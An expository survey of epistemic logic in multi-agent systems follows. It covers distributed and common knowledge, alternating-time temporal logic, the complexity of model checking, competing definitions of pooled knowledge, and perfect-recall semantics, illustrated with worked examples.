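# Distributed knowledge and perfect recall in multi-agent systems: definitions, uses and computational cost

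## Background: what agents know and what coalitions can do

Distributed knowledge is what a group of agents would know if its members pooled their information. Perfect recall is the assumption that agents remember everything they have observed. Both notions belong to epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. Computer scientists use them to describe and check systems in which several components (processors, robots, programs) act in one environment with different views of it. Researchers also study what a coalition, meaning any group of agents acting together, can bring about. If the members have perfect recall and each acts on its own observations, the general problem of checking such claims is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every case. Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) proved in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect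 Recall* that an algorithm does exist if the members, still with perfect recall, act on pooled observations.

### States and individual knowledge

A small example from Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates most of the definitions. Two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with three positions. The system has one state for each position (q0, q1 and q2), and each of the propositions pos0, pos1 and pos2 is true only in the matching state. Robot 1 senses the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2. Robot 2 senses the texture, which is the same at positions 0 and 1.

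The indistinguishability relation ∼ᵢ links states that agent i cannot tell apart. In the example, q0 ∼₁ q2 and q0 ∼₂ q1, and both relations also link every state to itself. Agent i knows φ in state q, written Kᵢφ, exactly when φ is true in every state q′ with q ∼ᵢ q′.

In q0, robot 1 cannot tell whether the state is q0 or q2. It knows that the carriage is not at position 1, because ¬pos1 is true in both states, but it does not know pos0. In q1 it knows the exact position, because no other state looks the same to it. The same rule covers knowledge about knowledge. In q0, robot 1 knows that robot 2 can tell whether the carriage is at position 2, because robot 2 can tell this in both q0 and q2.

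A possible-worlds model (or Kripke model) is a set of states with one such relation per agent and a record of which propositions are true in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* traces this reading of "knows" to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962. The relations here are equivalence relations, and their properties determine what kind of knowledge the model describes. Each state bears the relation to itself, so an agent can know only truths (Kᵢφ → φ). The relation is also transitive, so an agent that knows something knows that it knows it (Kᵢφ → KᵢKᵢφ). The definition doesn't require a robot to reason, or even to represent anything. As Jamroga and Penczek note, the person who builds such a model is usually a designer who sees the whole system and ascribes knowledge to the agents from outside.

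### What a group knows

"Everyone in A knows φ", written E_Aφ, holds when each member of group A knows φ. This condition is fairly weak, because everyone can know φ without everyone knowing that everyone knows it. In state q1, for example, robot 1 knows the carriage's position and robot 2 is unsure only between positions 0 and 1, so both know that the carriage is not at position 2 (¬pos2). But robot 2 cannot rule out q0, and in q0 robot 1 could not rule out q2, so robot 2 does not know that robot 1 knows ¬pos2.

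Common knowledge, written C_Aφ, means that everyone in A knows φ, everyone in A knows that everyone in A knows it, and so on without end. In the model, each further "everyone knows" adds one link to a chain of states, and each link can use any member's relation. C_Aφ therefore holds in q when φ is true in every state that a finite chain from q can reach. In the example, the chain q1 ∼₂ q0 ∼₁ q2 connects all three states, so the robots have common knowledge only of what is true in all of them, for instance that the carriage is at one of the three positions. Distributed knowledge, written D_Aφ, requires φ to be true only in the states that no member can rule out, so in q0 the two robots together know pos0.

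David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge*. The standard reference in computer science is Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), which arranges kinds of group knowledge in a hierarchy, with common knowledge at the top and distributed knowledge at the bottom. Its opening puzzle shows that the difference between the upper levels has practical effects.

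In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. All the children answer no the first k − 1 times, and the muddy ones answer yes to the k-th question. Suppose the muddy children are Alice and Bob. Alice sees mud only on Bob. If she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes to the first question. He answered no, so she can conclude that she is muddy.

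For k greater than 1, every child already knew the announced fact, yet without the announcement no muddy child ever works out the answer. Halpern and Moses attribute the difference to the depth of the group's knowledge. Before the father speaks, "everyone knows that everyone knows … that someone is muddy" holds with k − 1 repetitions of "everyone knows" but fails with k, and the children need k. The public announcement makes the statement true for any number of repetitions. Telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped.

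Common knowledge is also hard to attain. Halpern and Moses prove that agents cannot attain it where communication is not guaranteed, and show that they can attain it only in systems that support simultaneous coordinated actions. Practical distributed systems can neither guarantee nor detect such actions, so common knowledge is, strictly speaking, unattainable in them. Halpern and Moses also define weaker variants that agents can attain in many cases of interest. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a different notion of common knowledge for changing settings in which the traditional one never arises.

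### What a coalition can do

The models so far are static. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) model action with concurrent game structures in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. A concurrent game structure has finite sets of agents and states, and each state is labelled with the propositions true in it. The structure also specifies which actions are available to each agent in each state. At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. These choices form a joint move, and a transition function determines the next state from the current state and the joint move.

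For the robots, each of whom can push or wait with equal force, the transition function fits in a small table.

| Current state | Both push or both wait | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0 | q1 | q2 |
| q1 | q1 | q2 | q0 |
| q2 | q2 | q0 | q1 |

Dima and colleagues also include observations in the structure. Each agent can see the truth of a set of propositions, and it cannot tell apart two states that agree on all of them. Suppose the floor is dark only at position 1 and rough only at position 2. If robot 1 observes "dark" and robot 2 observes "rough", the relations ∼₁ and ∼₂ are the same as before.

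An agent's strategy assigns an available action to every history, which is a finite sequence of states that the system may have passed through. A coalition's strategy consists of one strategy per member. Its outcomes are all the infinite paths the system can take when the members follow their strategies and the other agents choose any available actions.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) puts this into formulas. The coalition operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means that A has a joint strategy that guarantees the goal after it, whatever everyone else does. The goals are temporal:

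- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ("next"): on every outcome, φ holds in the next state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ ("always"): on every outcome, φ holds now and in all later states.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ U ψ ("until"): every outcome reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds in all states before it.

"Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates "true until φ".

The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 means that robot 1 alone can keep the carriage away from position 1. It is true in q0, because robot 1 can wait in q0 and push in q2. From q0, the carriage then stays put if robot 2 waits and moves to q2 if robot 2 pushes. From q2, it stays put if robot 2 pushes and returns to q0 if robot 2 waits, so it never reaches q1. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F pos1, which means that robot 1 alone can bring the carriage to position 1, is false in q0. Whatever strategy robot 1 uses, the carriage never moves if robot 2 matches robot 1's action at every step. Together, the robots can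 bring the carriage to position 1 if robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits.

One side may be unable to guarantee an outcome even when the other side cannot guarantee the opposite. In q0, robot 1 cannot guarantee that the carriage stays where it is, since robot 2 might do the opposite of whatever robot 1 does. Robot 2 cannot guarantee that the carriage leaves, since robot 1 might do the same as robot 2. Alur and colleagues show that when agents take turns, either one side can guarantee the outcome or the other can guarantee its opposite.

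The same authors use a railway crossing to show what the operator adds to older temporal logics. CTL, the branching-time logic that ATL generalises, can express the requirement that while a train is outside the gate, there is some course of events in which it stays outside. That course of events might depend on the train's cooperation. ATL can express the requirement that, as long as the train has no permission to enter, the controller has a strategy to keep it out however the train behaves.

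All of this assumes perfect information, meaning that a strategy may depend on the actual state regardless of what the agents observe. Robot 1's successful strategy is to wait in q0 and push in q2, but its colour sensor cannot distinguish these two states, so a real robot 1 could not follow it.

Under perfect information, memory does not matter for ATL. If a coalition can guarantee one of these goals with a strategy that depends on the whole history, it can also do so with one that depends only on the current state. Memory does matter in ATL\*, the larger logic that lets temporal operators combine freely after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Suppose the two robots start in q0 and want the carriage to be at position 0 after one step and somewhere else after two. A strategy that depends only on the current state prescribes the same joint move in q0 both times, so it fails. With a strategy that uses the history, the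 robots can wait once and then push.

### Two questions and their cost

For a logic like this, model checking is the problem of deciding whether a formula holds in a given finite system, and satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether there is any system in which it holds. Schewe, in *ATL\* Satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete*, explains the difference in terms of design. One can model-check a system only after building it, whereas satisfiability concerns whether a system that makes the formula true exists to be built.

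*ATL Satisfiability is Indeed ExpTime-Complete*, by Walther, Lutz and colleagues, illustrates this with a voting example. Two agents must choose between outcomes p and q. The designer wants a procedure that always produces an outcome, lets the agents together secure either outcome but never both at once, and lets neither agent secure an outcome alone. Each requirement can be written as a short ATL formula. Whether any procedure meets all of them is a satisfiability question. In one that does, both agents vote, their choice wins if they agree, and the outcome is picked arbitrarily if they disagree. Checking whether a given piece of voting software meets the requirements is a model-checking problem.

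Whether a formula is satisfiable can depend on which other agents are in the system. For example, an agent may be able to force "p or q" in the next step without being able to force p or force q, if a second agent makes the final choice. This can't happen when the agent is alone, because it then chooses the next state itself and can force whichever of p and q holds there.

Complexity theory classifies such problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with input size. A problem is "complete" for a class when it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

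- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size. Satisfiability for basic epistemic logic is PSPACE-complete, as Jamroga and Penczek report.
- EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, roughly 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n. Satisfiability for ATL is EXPTIME-complete, as Walther and colleagues prove.
- Towers of exponentials come from putting exponentials in the exponent. 2EXPTIME, with running times around 2 to the power 2ⁿ, is a tower of height two, and Schewe shows that for ATL\* both model checking and satisfiability are complete for it.
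- Nonelementary problems outgrow every tower of fixed height. Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, study an extension of ATL in which agents keep their earlier strategies when a new coalition operator comes into play. Model checking there costs a tower whose height is the number of nested strategy quantifiers, so no fixed height covers all formulas.
- Undecidable problems have no algorithm that answers correctly on every input, however long it runs. Satisfiability for Laroussinie and Markey's logic is one.

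Model checking ATL under perfect information takes far less computation than anything on that list. The algorithm of Alur and colleagues works with sets of states and repeats one operation, which finds all states from which the coalition can force the next state into a given set. For ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1, it starts with the states where ¬pos1 is true, {q0, q2}. Robot 1 can force the next state into this set from q0 by waiting and from q2 by pushing, so the algorithm removes neither state, and the formula holds only in q0 and q2. For "eventually", the algorithm starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds states from which the coalition can force the next state into the set. For ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F pos1, it starts with {q1}, finds nothing to add, and stops.

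Each such computation takes time proportional to the number of transitions, and the algorithm performs one for each part of the formula, so the total time is O(m · ℓ) for a structure with m transitions and a formula of length ℓ. Alur and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for polynomial time. This result is the baseline for measuring how much complexity memory, pooling and limited observation add.

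The polynomial bound holds when the input lists every state and transition explicitly. It is measured in transitions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each, for example, have 1,024 joint moves in every state. A system with n true-or-false variables can also have up to 2ⁿ states, and practical tools accept a short program instead of the full list. For one such input language, van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge show in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* that the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, as hard as satisfiability.

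## Distributed knowledge: how a group's information is pooled

A group can tell two states apart if at least one of its members can. So a group A has distributed knowledge of φ in state q, written D_Aφ, exactly when φ is true in every state q′ such that q ∼ₐ q′ for every member a of A. This is the rule for individual knowledge applied to the intersection of the members' indistinguishability relations.

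Suppose agent a knows "p implies q" and agent b knows p. Neither needs to know q, yet q follows from what they know together. A model of this case has one state for each combination of truth values of p and q. Agent a can tell only whether "p implies q" is true, and agent b can tell only whether p is true.

| State | p | q | States a cannot rule out | States b cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
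| w1 | true | true | w1, w3, w4 | w1, w2 |
| w2 | true | false | w2 | w1, w2 |
| w3 | false | true | w1, w3, w4 | w3, w4 |
| w4 | false | false | w1, w3, w4 | w3, w4 |

In w1, agent a does not know q because it cannot rule out w4, where q is false, and agent b does not know q because it cannot rule out w2, where q is also false. The only world that neither agent can rule out is w1, and q is true there, so the two agents have distributed knowledge of q.

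Halpern and Moses describe the same idea with an imaginary agent whose view of the system consists of all the members' views. The group's distributed knowledge is exactly what this agent would know. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) call such an agent a "wise man" and contrast it with "any fool", who knows only what is common knowledge.

Halpern and Moses originally called distributed knowledge "implicit knowledge", but changed the name because other authors were using that phrase in a different sense. Some logicians avoid both names. In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer write G for "group knowledge" so as not to prejudge how the group holds it.

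In Halpern and Moses's hierarchy, the level just above distributed knowledge is "someone in A knows φ". Much of the work of a distributed algorithm is moving facts from the lower level to the higher one. Halpern and Moses give the example of deadlock, in which components wait for each other forever. The system has distributed knowledge of the deadlock from the start, and a detection algorithm makes it known to at least one processor. If all processors share one memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents, they all know the same things, so all levels of the hierarchy coincide.

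### Axioms and complexity

The intersection of equivalence relations is again an equivalence relation, so D_A obeys the same laws as individual knowledge, the system that logicians call S5:

- D_A(φ → ψ) → (D_Aφ → D_Aψ): the group's knowledge is closed under inference.
- D_Aφ → φ: only truths are distributed knowledge.
- D_Aφ → D_AD_Aφ, and ¬D_Aφ → D_A¬D_Aφ: the group has distributed knowledge of what it does and does not know in this sense.

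There is also a rule that if φ is valid, so is D_Aφ. Two further axioms connect different groups:

- D_Bφ → D_Aφ whenever B is a subset of A (monotonicity): new members never reduce what a group knows.
- D_{a}φ ↔ K_aφ: the distributed knowledge of a single agent is that agent's knowledge.

The example above follows from these laws without any model. If A = {a, b}, monotonicity gives D_A(p → q) from K_a(p → q) and D_A p from K_b p, and closure under inference then gives D_A q.

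Van der Hoek and colleagues consider one operator for the group of all agents and show that a system of this kind proves exactly the valid formulas. The axioms also hold in models where the group's relation is smaller than the intersection of the members' relations, so that the group can rule out states that no member can, and no formula of the language excludes those models. Van der Hoek and colleagues also point out that D_Aφ is a theorem only if K_aφ is a theorem for every agent, so distributed knowledge adds nothing if nothing is assumed about the situation. The operator is useful only for describing particular situations in which agents have different information.

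Monotonicity allows a larger group to know more, but does not guarantee it. Baltag and Smets (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge*, describe a closed box containing a penny and a quarter. Alice learns which side of the penny is up, Bob learns which side of the quarter is up, and Charles learns only whether the two match. None of them knows the state of the box, but any two of them have distributed knowledge of it, and the third adds nothing. Baltag and Smets extend the language with formulas of the form A ⪯ B, which mean that group A knows at least as much as group B. Such a formula holds when A can rule out every state that B can. In the box example, Alice and Bob together know at least as much as Charles, whichever way the coins lie.

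Definitions differ on whether a group can be empty. An empty group has no member who could rule out a state, so on a literal reading of the definition, every state counts as possible for it. Roelofsen's *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics* (2005) allows any subset of the agents as a group, and there D_∅φ means that φ is true in every state of the model. Baltag and Smets, like many others, require at least one member.

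Halpern and Moses (1992), in *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, show that satisfiability for S5 with several agents remains PSPACE-complete when the distributed knowledge operator D is added, but becomes EXPTIME-complete when common knowledge is added. With a single agent, satisfiability is only NP-complete (NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check).

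### Pooling by exchanging statements

The intersection does not specify how the members could combine what they know. Van der Hoek and colleagues imagine three computer scientists working on a proof that P ≠ NP. One has proved a lemma, another has proved a second lemma, and the third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the result. If they meet at a conference, they can conclude that P ≠ NP. If they had no way to combine their results, it would be unclear why that conclusion should count as distributed knowledge.

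This suggests a rival definition, *full communication*, under which φ is distributed knowledge exactly when the formulas that at least one member knows together entail φ. This means that φ is true in every state of every model where all of those formulas are true.

The collected formulas may contain K but not D. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) explain in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* that allowing D would make the definition circular, and they illustrate the problem with a six-state model. If we assume that D_A p holds in a certain state, the formula D_A p singles out that state, and the agents can use it to describe the other states and establish p. If we assume that D_A p fails there, the agents have nothing informative to tell each other, so it does fail. Both assumptions are consistent with the circular definition, so it does not settle whether D_A p is true.

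Any formula that is distributed knowledge under full communication is also distributed knowledge under the intersection definition. If a member knows a formula, it is true in every state that member cannot rule out, and so in every state that nobody in the group can rule out. Anything that the formulas known by the members together entail is also true in those states.

The converse fails. In a version of the box example with only two agents, a sees the penny and b sees the quarter. The language has a single proposition p, "the coins match", and no words for heads or tails.

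| State | Penny, quarter | p | a confuses it with | b confuses it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | heads, heads | true | u | v |
| t | tails, tails | true | v | u |
| u | heads, tails | false | s | t |
| v | tails, heads | false | t | s |

In s, agent a cannot rule out u and agent b cannot rule out v, but s is the only state both agents consider possible. D_A p therefore holds at s under the intersection definition.

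Under full communication the result is different, because no formula without D can distinguish s from t, or u from v. In both s and t, p is true and each agent confuses the state with one where p is false. The same holds for u and v, with true and false exchanged. Let ψ be any formula without D that a knows in s. Then ψ is true in s and u, and so also in t and v. The same reasoning applies to b, so every such formula that either agent knows in s is true in all four states. Since p is false in u, these formulas cannot entail p.

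Roelofsen uses a four-state model of this form. The original counterexample by van der Hoek and colleagues has six states, two of which turned out to be unnecessary.

The right definition depends on what counts as sharing. In s, agent a has ruled out v and agent b has ruled out u, but neither can say so in words the other would understand. Galimullin and Kuijer note that the agents could still share this information by other means, such as pointing at the states they consider impossible, speaking a richer language or merging their databases. The intersection definition requires only that the group has the information. This definition seems more natural for the components of a computer system, whose "knowledge" is a designer's description of their data, and it is also more common in the literature.

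### Models that look alike

We can reduce the four-state model to two states by merging s and t into m, where p is true, and u and v into n, where p is false. Neither agent can tell m from n, so this smaller model describes two agents who do not know whether the coins match.

The two models are *bisimilar*. A bisimulation pairs states of one model with states of the other. Paired states agree on all propositions, and if an agent in one of them cannot rule out some state, then in the other it cannot rule out a partner of that state. Here s and t pair with m, and u and v pair with n. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of basic epistemic logic, and logicians commonly treat them as the same epistemic situation. But bisimulation does not preserve distributed knowledge, since D_A p is true in s and false in m, where the intersection still contains n.

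Roelofsen observes in a 2005 draft, *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited*, that one can take this as an argument against the intersection definition, because bisimulation is such a robust standard of equivalence. One possible repair is to merge all look-alike states before intersecting. But then the agents in s no longer have distributed knowledge of p, even though one of them sees the penny and the other sees the quarter.

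Roelofsen's thesis instead keeps the definition and strengthens the standard of equivalence. A *collective bisimulation* imposes the second condition on every group as well as on every agent, so whenever a group cannot rule out a state in one model, it cannot rule out a partner of that state in the other. States paired in this way satisfy the same formulas, including those that contain D. The two coin models are not collectively bisimilar, because the group {a, b} can rule out every state except s in one model but cannot rule out n in the other.

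Roelofsen also tests equivalence with a game between a "spoiler" and a "duplicator". In each round, the spoiler chooses a group and moves, in either model, to a state that the group cannot rule out. The duplicator must answer with a corresponding move in the other model, and loses if the two current states ever differ on which propositions are true. If the language has finitely many propositions, two states satisfy the same formulas with D exactly when the duplicator can win the game for every number of rounds. From m and s, the spoiler wins in one round by choosing {a, b} and moving from m to n. The duplicator can only stay in s, where p is true.

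*Communication Pattern Logic* (2022) models updates in which the agents receive information from one another according to a given pattern, and proves that these updates preserve collective bisimilarity.

### When the two definitions agree

Van der Hoek and colleagues show that intersection and full communication agree in every finite model that is *distinguishing*, meaning that for any two states some formula is true in one and false in the other. In such a model, each set of states has a formula that describes it exactly, so agent b can tell a which of a's remaining possibilities to discard. Once every member has done this, a is left with exactly the states in the intersection. In the coin example, adding the words "heads" and "tails" is enough. Agent a can then report that the penny shows heads, b can report the same of the quarter, and p follows because both know that p means the coins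 match.

These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. Roelofsen traces the disagreement more specifically to cases where an agent has ruled out a state even though everything the agent knows is true in it. In s, for example, agent a has ruled out v, although every formula a knows is true in v. The definitions agree if this never happens and if, whenever a set of formulas is consistent with what an agent knows, they are all true together in some state the agent cannot rule out.

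Roelofsen's exact condition, published again in *Distributed knowledge* (2007), is weaker still. The definitions agree in a model if and only if, for every state and every group, each D-free formula consistent with the members' combined knowledge is true in at least one state that no member can rule out. The coin model violates this condition in s, because ¬p is consistent with everything a and b know but false in the only state that neither can rule out.

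### Twelve definitions and how they compare

Full communication is only one way to model an exchange of statements. Galimullin and Kuijer vary four features of the exchange:

- Form: the members share formulas they know, or they share their information in some way that does not depend on formulas.
- Amount: each member shares one formula, or a set of formulas that may be infinite.
- Order: the members share everything simultaneously, or they take turns, so that later speakers can use what they have heard. With sets of formulas, the turns may form an endless sequence (first, second, third and so on), or a longer one that continues after infinitely many steps.
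- Success: all members must learn φ, or one is enough.

Not every combination makes sense. If the members share no formulas, for example, there is nothing to count or put in order. Twelve combinations remain, and many are equivalent. The table lists the five that really differ, from hardest to easiest to satisfy. Each row implies all the rows below it, and none of these implications can be reversed.

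| What the members share | Who must learn φ | Number of equivalent variants |
|---|---|---|
| One formula each, in any order | One member or all | 4 |
| Sets of formulas, simultaneously or in a simple endless sequence | All members | 2 |
| Sets of formulas, simultaneously or in a simple endless sequence | At least one member | 2 |
| Sets of formulas, in a sequence of any length | One member or all | 2 |
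| Information without formulas | One member or all | 2 |

The bottom row is the intersection definition, and the top row is equivalent to full communication.

The variants in the top row coincide because agents can make conditional statements. Suppose a knows p and b knows "p implies q". If they take turns, b can wait to hear p and then announce q. If they speak simultaneously, b can say "if p, then q", with the same effect. A conditional statement also works when only one member would otherwise learn φ. That member adds "if everything the rest of you are telling me is true, then φ", and everyone learns φ.

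To separate the rows, Galimullin and Kuijer use situations with infinitely many facts. Suppose there are two endless lines of coins, all showing tails. Agent a sees one line and b sees the other, and both know that r is true exactly when the lines match at every position. If each agent may list infinitely many facts, both learn r. But a single formula mentions only finitely many coins, so if each agent may state only one, a mismatch further along remains possible and neither learns r. The example also shows why van der Hoek and colleagues need finite models. Any two states here differ on some coin, so the model is distinguishing, yet full communication still gives the agents less knowledge than the intersection does.

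In a variant of this example, r depends on whether the number of mismatches is even or odd. Agent b knows that r is true if the number is even, but a does not know which of the two r requires. Both know that r is false if there are infinitely many mismatches. After a has listed every coin, b finds no mismatches and concludes that r is true. Agent a cannot draw this conclusion, because no formula of epistemic logic expresses b's rule. Agent b cannot announce r either, because b learns it only when the endless list is complete and no turn is left. If the exchange may continue past that point, b announces r and both know it.

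A group may also need a longer sequence for even one member to learn the conclusion. In Galimullin and Kuijer's example, infinitely many facts are known only to a. Agents b and c each know an inexpressible rule for deriving new facts from them, and the conclusion depends on both sets of results. Agents b and c therefore have nothing useful to contribute until a has finished.

The four-state coin model separates the bottom row from all the others. In s, neither agent knows any formula that rules out a state, so they can't rule one out however much they talk.

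In a finite model, only finitely many statements can rule anything out, and each agent can combine its statements into one, so the definitions in the first four rows coincide. The choice for a finite system is therefore between sharing formulas and intersecting relations. The intersection definition is the only one of the five with known axioms. Research on agents with memory applies the same intersection to histories instead of states.

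### What was true before sharing and what is true after

In all twelve variants, if φ is distributed knowledge, the members could discover that φ had been true *before* they shared anything, but φ may no longer be true afterwards.

The standard example is the Moore sentence "p, and a does not know p", or p ∧ ¬K_a p. Agent a can never know it, because knowing the first half makes the second half false, but it can be distributed knowledge. Suppose there are two states, one where p is true and one where it is false, and b can tell them apart but a cannot. In the state where p is true, the Moore sentence is true. That state is also the only one that both agents consider possible, so a and b have distributed knowledge of the sentence. If b tells a that p is true, a learns that the sentence used to be true, and the sentence becomes false.

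D is in this sense a *static* operator, since it describes the information the group has now and leaves the model unchanged. Other logics have *dynamic* operators, which change the model to represent an actual exchange. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* introduces an operator R_A, where R_Aφ means that φ is true after the members of A have shared all their information. To evaluate it, one replaces each member's relation with the intersection of all the members' relations and checks φ in the new model. In the example, with A = {a, b} and φ the Moore sentence, D_Aφ is true but R_Aφ is false. For a plain fact such as p, however, D_A p holds exactly when R_AK_a p does.

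*Group Announcement Logic with Distributed Knowledge* uses a different operator, [A]φ, which means that φ is true after any joint public announcement in which the members of A state formulas they know. Agents outside the group also hear the announcement, and the members can share only what they can express. In state s of the coin model, R_AK_a p is true, but no announcement by a and b would lead a to know p.

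The difference also affects how much the members should reveal. Galimullin and Kuijer point out that sharing more never hurts under the static reading, because it can only rule out more states. But if the aim is for φ to be true afterwards, and φ requires someone not to know something, sharing everything may be a mistake.

### Mixed group knowledge and fallible evidence

Groups can also pool information that is itself common knowledge in a smaller group. Shi (2025), in *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge*, gives the example of a card game in which Bob and Carter form a team and share one card, and Alice holds another. Alice looks at the team's card, Bob and Carter look at hers, and everyone sees this happen. Alice now knows what follows from combining her own information with Bob and Carter's common knowledge, which is "distributed common knowledge". Bob and Carter now have "common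 distributed knowledge", because each has pooled information with Alice and the result is common knowledge between them.

One can then ask whether Bob and Carter commonly know everything that Alice knows. Shi answers such questions with algebra. Distributed knowledge corresponds to intersecting relations, and common knowledge to joining them into chains. On equivalence relations, these two operations form a lattice, a structure with simple laws for combining elements. For the card game, the laws imply that the answer is always yes. Shi proves that adding the lattice laws to the usual axioms for knowledge gives a complete logic for all such combinations, and extends this logic with operators for events in which agents read each other's information.

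Everything so far assumes that knowledge is infallible. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) drops this assumption. In its models, an agent has "hard" evidence, which is always true, and "soft" evidence, which may be misleading. Pooled hard evidence behaves like ordinary distributed knowledge and satisfies S5 and monotonicity. An agent fallibly knows a claim if the claim follows from true evidence that none of the agent's other evidence contradicts. Fallible group knowledge violates monotonicity.

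Their example is a murder trial in which the accused, Charles, is guilty if he committed the killing or intended to, and in fact he did both. Alice, the jury foreperson, has true evidence of intent and a false alibi from a friend of Charles. Bob, the detective, has a true eyewitness report of the killing and forged love letters that suggest there was no intent. Each of them fallibly knows that Charles is guilty, because Alice's alibi does not contradict her evidence of intent, and Bob's letters do not contradict his eyewitness report. But the alibi and the letters together suggest that Charles is innocent. If Alice and Bob share all their evidence, they have reasonable doubt, and neither still knows that Charles is guilty.

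Earlier authors treated this loss as an objection to the definition and proposed alternatives that restore monotonicity. Baltag and colleagues defend the definition. Agents with fallible knowledge cannot tell which of their beliefs are knowledge, so they cannot share only those. The best they can do is share all their evidence, including the misleading parts. Group knowledge under this definition is exactly what each member would know afterwards.

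## Perfect recall: how memory changes what agents and groups know

So far, an agent's knowledge has depended only on the current state. An agent with a memory can know more, because it can rule out a state that matches what it sees now but not what it saw earlier. To model memory, logicians apply the indistinguishability relation to histories instead of states. The definitions of Kᵢφ and D_Aφ otherwise stay the same. We still need to define which histories look the same to an agent.

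### Three kinds of memory

Three definitions are common:

- Memoryless: an agent cannot tell two histories apart if it makes the same observation in their last states.
- Synchronous perfect recall: an agent cannot tell two histories apart if they have the same length and it makes the same observation at every step.
- Asynchronous perfect recall: an agent cannot tell two histories apart if its two sequences of observations become identical once all consecutive repetitions are deleted.

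*Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) uses the synchronous definition of perfect recall, under which an agent has a complete record of its observations so far. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, define it without assuming a clock. In their example, an agent that goes through the local states l, l, l′, l, l remembers l, l′, l. It cannot notice a step that leaves its local state unchanged, but it notices the return to l.

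Suppose a light starts out red or green, keeps that colour for one or more steps, and then goes blank permanently. An agent sees only the light. The table shows whether the agent can tell two histories apart.

| Histories | Memoryless | Asynchronous perfect recall | Synchronous perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red, blank" and "green, blank" | no | yes | yes |
| "red, blank, blank" and "red, red, blank" | no | no | yes |

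Once the light is blank, a memoryless agent knows only that it is blank. An agent with asynchronous perfect recall also knows which colour the light was, and one with synchronous perfect recall knows both the colour and when the light went out.

An agent with perfect recall keeps all the information it once had and can use it to reason about the present, but some of its knowledge can still disappear. Witzel (2010), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators*, gives the example "I know that I don't know p", which stops being true when the agent learns p.

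According to *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, researchers often assume perfect recall because it means assuming that agents make the best possible use of what they observe. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* describes it as a standard assumption in computer security, where underestimating what an attacker can infer would be dangerous. It is also an idealisation. Halpern and colleagues note that an agent with perfect recall generally needs an unlimited number of local states, so checking claims about its knowledge takes a lot of computation.

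Halpern and colleagues also use "perfect recall" for a property that one can test in a system whose local states are already fixed. An agent has perfect recall if, whenever its local state is the same at two points, it went through the same sequence of local states to reach both (again without repetitions). Equivalently, the agent never again considers possible a course of events that it once ruled out.

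The result of this test can depend on how one models the agent. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters wake a person once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase the memory of the first waking. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* points out that the agent does not have perfect recall if the model includes local states in which the agent is asleep, because "awake" and "awake, asleep, awake" are different sequences that end in the same local state. If the model leaves out sleep and the agent is unaware of time passing, the two wakings count as one, which is more compatible with perfect recall.

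Witzel shows that the two versions of the test are equivalent for knowledge but not for beliefs that may be false. An agent with false beliefs can remember every epistemic state it has been in and still consider possible a history it had earlier ruled out.

### Remembering one's own actions

The three definitions above mention only observations. Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013), in *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, use the synchronous definition and also give a variant in which an agent remembers its own past actions. They note that the variant can be translated into the basic version by turning each action into a proposition. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall*, include actions in their basic definition. In their model, an agent that moves from state w₁ to w₂ by action 0 remembers the history (w₁, 0, w₂).

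An example from *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) shows why an agent may need to remember its actions as well as its observations. The agent moves to a state u, which looks the same as another state, v. The move could not have led to v, so an agent that remembers where it was and what it did knows that it is in u. If a different move would have led to v, the agent cannot rule out v by remembering its observations alone.

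The choice makes no difference if the agent follows a fixed deterministic strategy based on its observations and the model contains only histories that this strategy allows, because the agent can then work out its past actions from its past observations. The choice matters when the model also contains histories in which the agent acted differently, as models of what a coalition could achieve usually do.

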